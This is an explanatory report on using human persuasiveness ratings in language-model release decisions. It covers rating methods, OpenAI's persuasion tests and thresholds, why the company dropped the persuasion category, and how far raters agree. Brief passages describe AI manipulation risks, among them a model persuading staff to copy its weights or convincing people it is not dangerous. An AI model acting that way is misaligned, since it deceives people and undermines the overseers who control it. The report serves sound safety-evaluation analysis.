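# Human ratings of persuasiveness as criteria for releasing language models

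## What is a persuasiveness rating, and how can one decide a release?

A persuasiveness rating is a person's judgement of how persuasive a text is, given as a number on a short scale or by choosing the better of two texts. Designers of health campaigns have used such ratings for years to pick among draft advertisements before paying to run them. More recently, researchers have applied the method to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024 OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, included human ratings in the tests that informed its decision to release a new model. Such tests respond to the worry that a model that writes very persuasive text could help someone run a fraud or an election campaign built on falsehoods with far fewer people than before.

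Several steps lie between one reader's opinion of one text and a decision about a product, and each of them adds an assumption.

### Persuasion, perceived and actual

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as a deliberate effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to how that person makes decisions. (LLM is short for large language model.) The term covers rational persuasion, which openly offers arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly, for instance by planting a false belief. Safety tests are mostly about the harm manipulation can do. But raters often cannot tell from a finished text which kind it is, because an invented statistic reads much like a real one.

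Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive a rater judges a text to be, whether or not it changed the rater's mind. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages*, a Japanese questionnaire study, defines the same idea as the subjective likelihood that a message will persuade. Actual persuasiveness is how much a text changes its readers' beliefs, intentions or behaviour, measured against a control group or another text.

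Suppose an office tries two notices to stop people leaving dirty mugs in the sink. One makes a well-written argument about hygiene and respect for colleagues. The other says, "Rosa stays twenty minutes late every evening to wash these." If the staff rate both notices, they may well give the argument 4 out of 5 and the line about Rosa 2, because the argument looks more like a persuasive text. Those ratings measure perceived persuasiveness. To measure actual persuasiveness, somebody has to count the dirty mugs in weeks with each notice and in weeks with none, and the line about Rosa may turn out to work better. The ratings can also mislead because the colleagues who give the hygiene notice top marks may be the ones who always washed their mugs, so it couldn't have improved their behaviour.

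Much of the early research on persuasion by language models measured ratings but not actual effects. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception by these models, notes that studies in which people ranked arguments in pairs had measured only self-reported persuasiveness, and describes the link between perceived and actual effect as relatively weak. Communication researchers disagree about how weak this link is. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study of targeted advertisements that itself relied on a 5-point rating, cites both critics who doubt that better-rated messages work better and newer randomised studies that support the ratings.

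### Two ways of asking

In the more familiar task, a rater reads one text and scores it. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, an experiment with messages about physical activity, used three questions. Was the material convincing? Would inactive people of your age be more likely to become active after reading it? Would it help to convince your friends and family? Each question had four answers, from "definitely no" (0 points) to "definitely yes" (3 points), so a text could score from 0 to 9. Two of the three questions require a prediction about other people, and a reader can confidently answer yes to them without becoming more active. OpenAI's raters scored arguments from 1 to 5 against a written rubric.

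In the other task, raters see two texts side by side and say which is more persuasive, so they don't have to decide what a score of 3 means. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) justifies this choice on the grounds that people find it hard to sort texts into fine grades of persuasiveness and much easier to say which of two is more persuasive. Annotators in that study also marked how large the difference was, up to "heavily more", which they were to choose only if they could clearly point to the reason. But they were asked which text *uses more persuasive language*, a question about style that a rater could answer correctly even if neither text would persuade anyone.

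The two tasks produce different numbers. Scores can be averaged, and an average of 3.7 seems as if it would mean the same thing next year. Choices produce a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a given model's text. A win rate of 50% means that the model did as well as its opponent, but it doesn't measure how persuasive either was.

### From a rating to a decision

To produce a sample of texts for rating, testers pick topics, write prompts, and choose which version of the model will answer them. The version matters a good deal because a model that declines to argue produces nothing persuasive to rate. In one automated test by Dementaviciute and colleagues, models were told to write paragraphs supporting false claims for another model to read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored poorly because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers counted only paragraphs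 that argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. A low score can therefore reflect unwillingness to argue, which a determined user may get around. Developers can avoid mistaking unwillingness for inability by testing a model before its final safety training.

Next, people rate the texts. A careful tester gives each text to several raters, hides who or what wrote it, and shuffles the order. Each text's score is its average rating, and the model's score is the average across its texts.

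That average means little unless it is compared with a human baseline, a set of human-written texts on the same topics that the same raters score in the same way. The following invented figures show how the comparison works.

| Score | Share of human texts | Share of model texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |

The human texts average 3.0 and the model's 3.7. A tester can also draw one text at random from each column and compute how often the model's text scores higher. For example, 40% of the model's texts scored 4, and each of these beats the 70% of human texts that scored 3 or less, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Adding up the other rows in the same way gives 0.56. The two texts tie in a further 24% of draws, and counting each tie as half a win gives 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68. This is the probability of superiority,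 the chance that a randomly chosen model text is rated above a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI (2024) used this statistic in the safety report on its model o1 and read it as a rough percentile, so a model at 68% would stand at about the 68th percentile of the human writers. Taken literally, the definition counts only outright wins, which would give 56% here, so the treatment of ties alone can change a model's result by twelve points.

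The tester then compares the result with a release threshold, a score or risk level at which a release is blocked or requires further safeguards. In the o1 report, the 95th percentile marked clearly superhuman persuasion. Scores like these fed into an overall risk level for persuasion, and OpenAI (2024) stated that only models rated "medium" or below after safety measures could be released.

Thresholds like this belong to a safety framework, a developer's published rules linking measured capabilities to decisions on development and release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical one. For each danger that it covers, it gives an account of how severe harm could come about and describes the capabilities that would make the harm likelier. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still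 in development. (Persuasion is no longer among the dangers that this framework tracks.)

In the last step, people decide what to do with the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. They don't have to treat a test score as final. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, testers compare results with performance levels set in advance, but the finding is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For harmful manipulation, the framework sets no levels, and OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

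Developers report the outcome in a system card, which describes a model's safety tests at release. The o1 report is one example, and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* OpenAI committed to keep publishing such findings with each major model. The card is usually the only way for outsiders to learn who the raters were and what they compared.

### Reliability and validity

The quality of a decision made this way depends on the reliability and validity of the measure it starts from. A measure is reliable if the same texts get about the same scores when other raters judge them, or when the same raters judge them again a month later. It is valid to the degree that it measures what its users need it to measure.

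A measure can be reliable without being valid. *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* repeats an illustration by the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller, who imagine a yardstick that is 40 inches long instead of 36. Everyone who uses it to measure a six-foot man will get the same wrong answer, just under five feet five. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the error; that takes a second, accurate instrument. *Validity concerns with the Revised Study Process Questionnaire (R-SPQ-2F)*, a study of a questionnaire for students, states that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. If a text's score depends mainly on who read it, the score cannot measure much about the text.

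Ratings of persuasiveness can be consistent without being accurate. A panel that responds to polish might agree closely, year after year, that a fluent, well-organised text deserves a 5, even if plainer texts are the ones that change minds. High agreement would then be evidence of the raters' shared taste.

A similar problem has appeared in automated tests of persuasion, in which language models act as the reader or the judge. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published tests and ran them all on the same fifteen models. To check reliability, they compared the results from two halves of each test's items. On eight of the nine tests the halves agreed well, with coefficients between 0.82 and 0.99 (1 would be perfect agreement). Yet those eight tests ranked the models quite differently, with an average correlation between two rankings of 0.25, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no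 relation. The tests cannot all be measuring the same thing, and there is no accepted true measure of persuasiveness to settle which is right. The study shows that a developer can learn little about a test's validity from the consistency of its results. It did not cover human ratings, which may do better.

Validity also has a narrower meaning for a release decision than in most research. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks a danger only if tests exist that closely follow the potential for severe harm. A rating would therefore have to follow actual persuasiveness, and persuasiveness on a test topic would have to be some evidence of what a propagandist could do with the model.

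### Why a threshold asks more than a comparison

Fairly crude ratings can be enough to show whether model A writes more persuasively than model B. If the raters are all half a point too generous, both scores rise by about half a point and the difference between them stays about the same. But if a release depends on whether a model scores below 4.0, the same generosity can put a harmless model above the threshold, and equally strict raters can leave a dangerous one below it.

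Scoring human texts alongside the model's removes part of this problem, because a generous panel will also rate the human texts generously. But the threshold's meaning then depends on which human texts the tester chose. Suppose the tester in the invented example above had picked weaker human writers, whose texts each scored one point lower (except those already at 1). The model's texts would be the same, but its probability of superiority would rise from 68% to 87%. A threshold of 80% would then stop a model that it would have cleared against the original writers. A threshold has a fixed meaning only if the baseline, the topics and the raters' standards stay the same from one model to the next, or if someone measures how much they have changed.

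The models used in persuasion tests do change in practice. OpenAI warned in the o1 report that some persuasion results might differ slightly from those in an earlier report, partly because it had since updated GPT-4o, a model used for comparison. For the *o3-mini system card*, OpenAI ran the human persuasion tests on a nearly finished version of the model and judged that the results remained valid for the released version. Such differences matter little for a general comparison of models, but either kind could change whether a score close to the threshold falls above or below it.

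Chance also matters more when a model is close to the threshold. If the threshold is a probability of superiority of 95%, and random variation in the choice of raters and texts gives the measured figure a standard error of two points, about two-thirds of repeat tests would land within two points of the true figure. A model whose true figure is 85% will almost never score above the threshold by chance, but one at 93% will do so about one time in six. A model at 97%, which ought to be stopped, will score below the threshold equally often, and a model at exactly 95% is as likely to score above it as below. Using more raters and texts would reduce the standard error but would not correct for raters who reward polish.

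Releasing a dangerous model to the public is a worse mistake than holding back a harmless one, which delays a product. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin and acting before a model reaches the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. To set such a margin for persuasiveness ratings, a developer would first have to know how large their errors are.

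## How have developers used human persuasion tests in release decisions?

OpenAI's published documents cover its release rule on persuasion from the rule's introduction in 2023 to its end in 2025. The human ratings came after the rule and never matched it well.

### Four levels of effect

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risks, those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act on their own, and persuasion, which included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information).

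OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, as in a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. The framework therefore sorted models by the kind of human persuasion they could produce cheaply.

| Level | The model's content is as effective as | OpenAI's reason for concern |
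|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Little, since such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, biased journalism or scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
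| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Each level describes how persuasive the content actually is, not how readers would rate it. OpenAI attached no numbers to the levels and called its estimates speculative. It also didn't define "country-wide change agent", though the phrase suggests someone like the leader of a national movement. The gap between medium and high is therefore very wide. A presidential candidate's speechwriter is probably more effective than a typical op-ed, but few speechwriters change a country, and the framework gives no way to classify a model that is as persuasive as such a speechwriter.

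OpenAI planned to assess each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. For the first assessment, testers would use versions trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst case. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was rated medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing it only if its risk was rated high or below.

The framework describes a hypothetical case in which a newly trained model is rated high in persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, and the company can't release the model until safeguards lower its rating to medium. Meanwhile, the company tightens its security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal the unprotected version. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests or giving access only to trusted customers.

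OpenAI also sketched tests that could place a model on the scale. Some would check whether articles by the model shift political opinions more than articles by people do, or whether a long-running chat with a digital "friend" shifts them. Others would check whether readers give more to a charity, install a browser extension, or type their passwords into a fake login page. Some would have used OpenAI's own staff, to see whether the model could get them to run code with a hidden flaw or to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All of these tests measure what people believe or do afterwards, so a developer that uses ratings to apply the 2023 levels has to show that the ratings track these outcomes.

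### GPT-4o and changes of opinion

The first major test of this kind, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), directly measured how far the model changed people's political opinions. Researchers registered the thresholds for each risk level before they collected the data, which prevents a company from changing the thresholds after it sees the results.

For text, participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about selected political topics, and the test compared the effect with that of articles by professional human writers. Overall, the model's articles and chats were no more persuasive than the professionals' articles, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve instances. Based on these results, OpenAI judged that the text version had "marginally" crossed from low risk into medium.

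It is hard to tell how strong that evidence was, because OpenAI's account doesn't define "did better" or give the registered thresholds. If the phrase means only that the model's average was higher, three out of twelve is a poor result, since a model exactly as good as the professionals would come out ahead about half the time. Three is a lot if it means that the model was ahead by more than chance could explain.

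In the voice test, more than 3,800 participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either the model or a human as the speaker, and researchers measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. All the participants lived in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably so that the experiment couldn't change the outcome of a close race. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the voice version low, even though the framework described medium as "comparable" to typical human persuasion.

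The researchers surveyed participants again a week later. The remaining effect was 0.8% for conversations with the model and −0.72% for its clips, so hardly any of the persuasion seems to have lasted. OpenAI gave no matching figures for the human speakers, whose effects may have faded just as fast. After the follow-up survey, participants heard clips arguing for the other side, to undo any remaining influence.

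The Safety Advisory Group recommended classifying GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk for everything else. Under the framework, a model's overall risk level is its highest level in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. This didn't affect its release, since medium was allowed. If OpenAI had set the threshold one level lower, three comparisons out of twelve would have been enough to require further safeguards.

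### ChangeMyView

OpenAI had turned to ratings by September 2024, when it published the *o1 System Card* for o1-preview and o1-mini, early models in a family that works through problems at length before answering. The card reported two persuasion tests with human participants, neither of which measured whether anyone's opinion changed.

The first test took its name and material from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. A user posts an opinion, such as that guests should take their shoes off by default, and gives reasons for it. Other users try to change the poster's mind, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that succeeds.

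OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies people had written, and prompted its models to write replies too. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, either a person's or a model's, and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a custom rubric. OpenAI gathered 3,000 evaluations.

The test measures perceived persuasiveness, although OpenAI described it as a direct measure of persuasiveness. On Reddit, a delta at least records a poster's claim that their mind changed. OpenAI's evaluators graded replies aimed at someone else. They may never have held the opinion being challenged, and they were not asked to report any change in their own views.

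OpenAI used the grades to calculate the probability of superiority, the chance that a model's reply outscores a human one, and called it the model's "persuasiveness percentile". The name can mislead in two ways. A percentile normally gives one person's position among many, whereas this figure compares two sets of replies, and a model whose replies vary a lot in quality can get the same figure as one whose replies are all fairly good. The people in the comparison were also forum users whose replies OpenAI had selected as persuasive, not a sample of the public or of professional persuaders.

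OpenAI published a score for each model in September. GPT-3.5, the oldest, scored 50.2%, about level with the human replies. GPT-4o scored 78.1%, and after mitigation o1-mini scored 69.5% and o1-preview 81.8%. The GPT-3.5 result is somewhat suspect because OpenAI had chosen the human replies for their persuasiveness. Either a fairly weak model could already argue as well as successful forum users, or the evaluators were rewarding something that even weak models do well, such as writing fluently.

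The version of o1-preview without safeguards scored 75.7%, six points below the version with them. OpenAI tests models before adding safeguards because it expects the worst case there. In this test, doing only that would have produced a lower score than testing the released version, so a developer that wants the worst case from ratings has to test both.

Three months later, in its December report on o1, OpenAI put GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini all at roughly 80 to 90%. o1-mini's figure had risen by about ten points or more. OpenAI explained that it had used a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but neither change explains o1-mini's rise. The evaluators, the rubric or the selection of human replies may have changed, or the rise may be partly chance. A ten-point shift is about as large as the gap between these models and OpenAI's 95% mark for clearly superhuman performance.

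It may have been impossible for any model to pass that mark. Suppose 10% of the human replies get a 5, as in the invented table in the previous section, and every reply by the model gets a 5. The model then wins 90% of random pairs and ties the other 10%. Its probability of superiority is 90% if only wins count, or 95% if a tie counts as half a win. Neither figure exceeds 95%, even though no model could do better on this scale.

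The highest possible score is 100% minus the share of human replies that got the top grade of 5, or minus half that share if ties count as half. A model can therefore score above 95% only if fewer than 5% of the human replies got a 5, or fewer than 10% if ties count as half. OpenAI published neither that share nor how it treated ties. A model score of 90% would show only that the share was at most 10%, or 20% if ties count as half, so it would not establish whether a score above 95% was possible. If the share was too large, the test could not have detected superhuman persuasion in any model.

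### Political messages side by side

In the second test, people chose between messages instead of grading them. Models wrote short political messages for social media, and evaluators picked the more persuasive of two, as if they had come across both while scrolling. OpenAI varied the prompts so that the models tried different strategies, including sarcasm, disparaging an opponent, aiming to go viral, and reasoned argument. Both messages in a pair came from the same prompt and took the same side, so evaluators couldn't simply choose the side they agreed with. Each model's score was its win rate against GPT-4o.

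In September o1-preview won 53.9% of its comparisons after mitigation and 48.8% before it. The two versions of o1-mini won 46.8% and 48.3%. OpenAI observed that o1-preview after mitigation came first on both human tests, followed by GPT-4o and then o1-preview before mitigation, and took this "strikingly similar" order as a sign that the tests were robust. The similarity is some evidence of that, since the tests used different tasks and different kinds of writing. But people judged a text in both tests, so the rankings may have matched only because evaluators reward the same surface qualities in a forum reply and in a social media post.

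By December the order had changed, with the pre-mitigation version of o1 recording a win rate of 47.1% against the latest version of GPT-4o. o1-preview and o1-mini showed no substantial improvement over GPT-4o either. OpenAI left out the released version of o1 because safety training had taught it to refuse political persuasion. In January 2025, in its report on o3-mini, a smaller and faster model, OpenAI gave o1 a win rate of 53.3% against the latest GPT-4o, but did not state which version of o1 it had used.

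One problem is that GPT-4o, the model used for comparison, kept changing. According to OpenAI, the newer version better reflected users' preferences, which may also have brought its messages closer to the evaluators' taste. A win rate against a changing model can show whether the newest model is much more persuasive than the one already released, but it can't place either of them on the 2023 scale, which compares models with people.

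### From scores to a risk level

OpenAI's testing team linked particular test results, which it called "indicators", to possible risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed these indicators and decided on a risk level for each danger. When a score reached an indicator's threshold, or looked likely to reach it soon, the group analysed the data further before deciding, and could still conclude that the model hadn't reached that risk level.

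The group rated o1 medium for persuasion. OpenAI explained that the model's arguments were about as persuasive as human writing on the same topics, but that it did not "outperform top human writers" and so did not reach high. OpenAI never stated that 95% on ChangeMyView was the indicator for high, though its wording suggests that it used the figure in roughly that way.

Inferring a risk level from a test score is the weakest step in the procedure. The framework defines high risk as being as effective as a country-wide change agent. OpenAI judged that o1 fell short of this because people rated its replies above those of forum users 80 to 90% of the time, rather than more than 95%. But a score of 97% would have shown only that evaluators nearly always preferred its replies to good Reddit comments, not that it could swing an election. Nor does a score of 85% rule out a dangerous model, because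 a campaign could rely on personal conversations, repetition or volume, none of which the test includes. OpenAI acknowledged part of this when it called its results a lower bound on the risk and said that weeks of repeated contact with a model might have effects that its tests with people would miss.

The group was cautious in keeping o1's rating at medium after mitigation, even though the released version refused to write political persuasion, which could have justified a low rating. The medium rating didn't stop the release, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against persuasion because the risk had recently risen to that level. The refusals were part of that work.

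### The tests shrink

The January report on o3-mini included the same two human tests. The model again scored between 80 and 90% on ChangeMyView, and it lost to GPT-4o in the side-by-side comparison.

A month later, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* kept ChangeMyView and dropped the side-by-side test. Deep research searches the web and writes long, structured reports. It too scored 80 to 90%, and OpenAI rated it medium, but for a different reason. Although deep research writes "impressive structured arguments", it is slow, expensive to run and wordy, and OpenAI limits how often people can use it, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose something cheaper and faster. This is a sensible point about how propagandists work, but it differs from the framework's test, which assumed that a model's output would cost almost nothing and measured only how effective it was.

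In the same report, OpenAI announced that it was reconsidering its approach. It explained that the danger depends on persuasive content and also on how someone tailors that content to individuals, spreads it widely and presents it over time. Influence operations that OpenAI had caught on its own platform often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. A test in which a stranger reads a single reply once and grades it from 1 to 5 includes none of these features.

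OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, also from February 2025, reported persuasion results from two automated games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to manipulate another, but no test with human participants. GPT-4.5 achieved the best results so far on some of the games' measures, and OpenAI again gave a rating of medium risk.

| Model | Report | What people did | Result | Persuasion level |
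|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Gave their opinions after exposure | Text ahead of professionals in 3 of 12 instances; voice had 65% and 78% of the human effect | Medium for text, low for voice |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Graded replies; chose between messages | About 70 to 80% on ChangeMyView; win rates of 47 to 54% | Medium |
| o1 | December 2024 | Graded replies; chose between messages | 80 to 90%; win rate of 47.1% before mitigation | Medium |
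| o3-mini | January 2025 | Graded replies; chose between messages | 80 to 90%; lost to GPT-4o | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Graded replies | 80 to 90% | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Nothing | No human result | Medium |

Over about six months, OpenAI went from measuring opinions to collecting ratings to using no human participants, and the level for text stayed at medium throughout. None of the results came out above medium, so none blocked a release. The models may all have belonged at medium, which covers everything from an ordinary op-ed to a national movement. But since the level stayed the same when the type of evidence changed, there is little reason to think the ratings affected any decision.

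### What the reports leave out

To check the ratings, an outsider would need to know who the evaluators were. The reports on the o1 models, o3-mini and deep research don't give the evaluators' number, nationality or politics, or explain how OpenAI found them. They also don't mention how many people graded each reply, how often graders agreed, or whether evaluators knew that some replies came from a model. OpenAI describes the rubric as custom but doesn't print it, so readers can't tell whether a 5 meant that a reply would change the poster's mind or that it was well argued.

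The figure of 3,000 evaluations could be the total or the number for each model. If it was the total, and OpenAI divided it evenly among the human replies and the six model versions in its September results, each would have received about 430 grades. The written accounts give no margin of error for the percentiles or win rates, so a reader can't judge whether 47.1% and 53.3% really differ.

The GPT-4o report is better on some of these points. It gives the number of participants in the voice test and the states they came from, but it gives neither for the text test, which raised the model's rating to medium.

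In the same documents, OpenAI gave more detail about other tests that used human judges. In September, it reported that 44 biology experts had made 5,575 comparisons between answers by models and answers by other experts. For the nuclear tests of o1, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government, trained them on its risk levels and had them pass a 20-question quiz. If a specialist rated a conversation with the model as high risk, others reviewed it. The reviewers lowered the ratings of all four conversations first rated high risk. In the equivalent test of o3-mini, they lowered all eight high ratings.

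Those twelve reversals are good evidence that one person's first rating is a poor basis for a serious decision, even when the rater is a trained expert with a clear description of each level. OpenAI did not report giving the people who rated persuasiveness such training or having their ratings reviewed a second time, though it may have done both.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new framework that dropped persuasion and tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI argued that many of the problems around persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on labelling the origin of digital content and its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. OpenAI said it would keep studying how its models persuade people and form relationships with them.

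OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three controls in place of a release threshold: the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These controls govern what a released model may do and what happens to people who abuse it, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which the company would have to hold a model back.

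The formal reason was that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion. A danger now had to satisfy five conditions:

- There is a plausible route from the model's abilities to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely follow that harm.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
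- People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI didn't state which of these conditions persuasion failed. The second is an obvious candidate, given OpenAI's doubts in February about its own tests. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique on an AI blog, could find only the fifth as a technical explanation, and objected to it. Thezvi accepted the idea behind it, that society can cope with some harms after they begin, but argued that persuasion could be impossible to stop or undo because the people who might do so would have been persuaded not to. At the old critical level, a model could presumably persuade people that it wasn't dangerous.

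Other critics worried about harms well below that level. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, includes several of their reactions. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, thought the decision ignored people for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and those living in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-made deception, called the change a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might drop a risk from their rules just as their models approached it.

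One safety researcher, who had no connection with OpenAI and asked to remain anonymous, defended the change to Goldman and Kahn. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

OpenAI's results support him on the measurement. Every model since December had scored within the same ten-point range on ChangeMyView, and the company had concluded that the test did not capture the important factors. That is a good argument for dropping the ratings, but a weaker one for dropping the persuasion category. The 2025 framework also lists "Research Categories" for dangers that aren't ready for full tracking, including some that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to that list. It could have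 put persuasion there too, which thezvi would have preferred to outright removal, and committed to developing better tests.

The new framework also dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. That is hard to reconcile with the December report, where OpenAI said it had strengthened safeguards against persuasion because the risk level had risen to medium. The claim is accurate for releases, since a medium rating never stopped one and persuasion was never rated higher.

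### The rules since then

While OpenAI was rewriting its framework, the European Union was drafting a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft at the time because it made testing for the risk that a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. The final code, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers who sign its safety chapter must assess.

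In April 2025, thezvi regretted that similar frameworks at other developers did not cover persuasion. That September, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework. The level covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially and systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Like OpenAI's 2023 levels, it is based on effects on people rather than on ratings.

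OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets no performance levels for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's staff could still consider persuasiveness ratings among other evidence before a release, but no particular rating would require them to delay it.

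## How far do raters agree on what is persuasive?

OpenAI published no figures on how often its evaluators agreed with each other, though other researchers who collect similar ratings usually do. Several recent studies have found that two people who compare the same texts agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Averaging more ratings can remove much of the problem if people disagree out of carelessness or indecision, but if they find different things persuasive, the average may not match anyone's opinion.

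### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Suppose two people each pick 90% of texts at random and call them persuasive. On average, both will say yes to 81% of the texts and no to 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

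Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the two raters above, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0, and they would need to agree on 91% of the texts to reach 0.5. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for more than two raters.

Percentage agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), pairs of people read 53 transcripts of AI agents influencing one another. On yes-or-no questions about the kinds of influence in a transcript, they agreed 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. When they checked whether an automated scorer had labelled particular passages correctly, they agreed 76% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% in the first task and 72% in the second. Chance agreement was probably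 higher in the second because most of the labels looked right, so both raters usually answered yes.

In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The following invented scores show how to compute it.

| Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Squared difference |
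|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two scores for the same text, which is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores, whichever texts they belong to. The squared differences of the 45 possible pairs add up to 180, so the average is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The raters gave the same score to only one of the five texts, but their scores for the same text were closer together than scores picked at random. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from alphas between 0.667 and 0.8.

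The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or chance. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.3, 30% of the variation in individual scores comes from the texts. One version ignores consistent differences in strictness, so two raters who always differ by exactly one point have an ICC of 1. Another counts those differences as disagreement. The first is good enough for ranking texts, but a tester who compares an average score with a fixed threshold needs the second.

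Kappa, alpha and the ICC tend to fall when scores are bunched together. Suppose two raters give five texts nothing but 4s and 5s. They agree on one text at 4 and another at 5, and differ on the other three. Alpha is then −0.08, much lower than in the table, even though the raters are never more than a point apart. *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand people in persuasive conversations, reports no agreement coefficient for human ratings of the quality of its answers, because most were near the top of a 5-point scale. Ratings may bunch in the same way for a developer whose models all write well.

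### Low agreement in recent studies

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected judgements of 13 students and nine versions of language models debating government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK. Seven crowd workers judged each of 1,386 pairs of short excerpts, choosing either speaker or a tie. The speakers being compared took the same political side. The workers agreed little in their choices (alpha = 0.188). Their ratings of how confident they were in each choice agreed even less (alpha = 0.04), so a comparison that one worker found easy was hardly any easier for the others.

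Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) found even lower agreement in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where 288 Americans chose between arguments for banning single-use plastics, all written by a language model. Each participant judged ten pairs from a set of 50 and could not call a tie. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and alpha was 0.118. On average, about 65% of people preferred the more popular argument in a pair.

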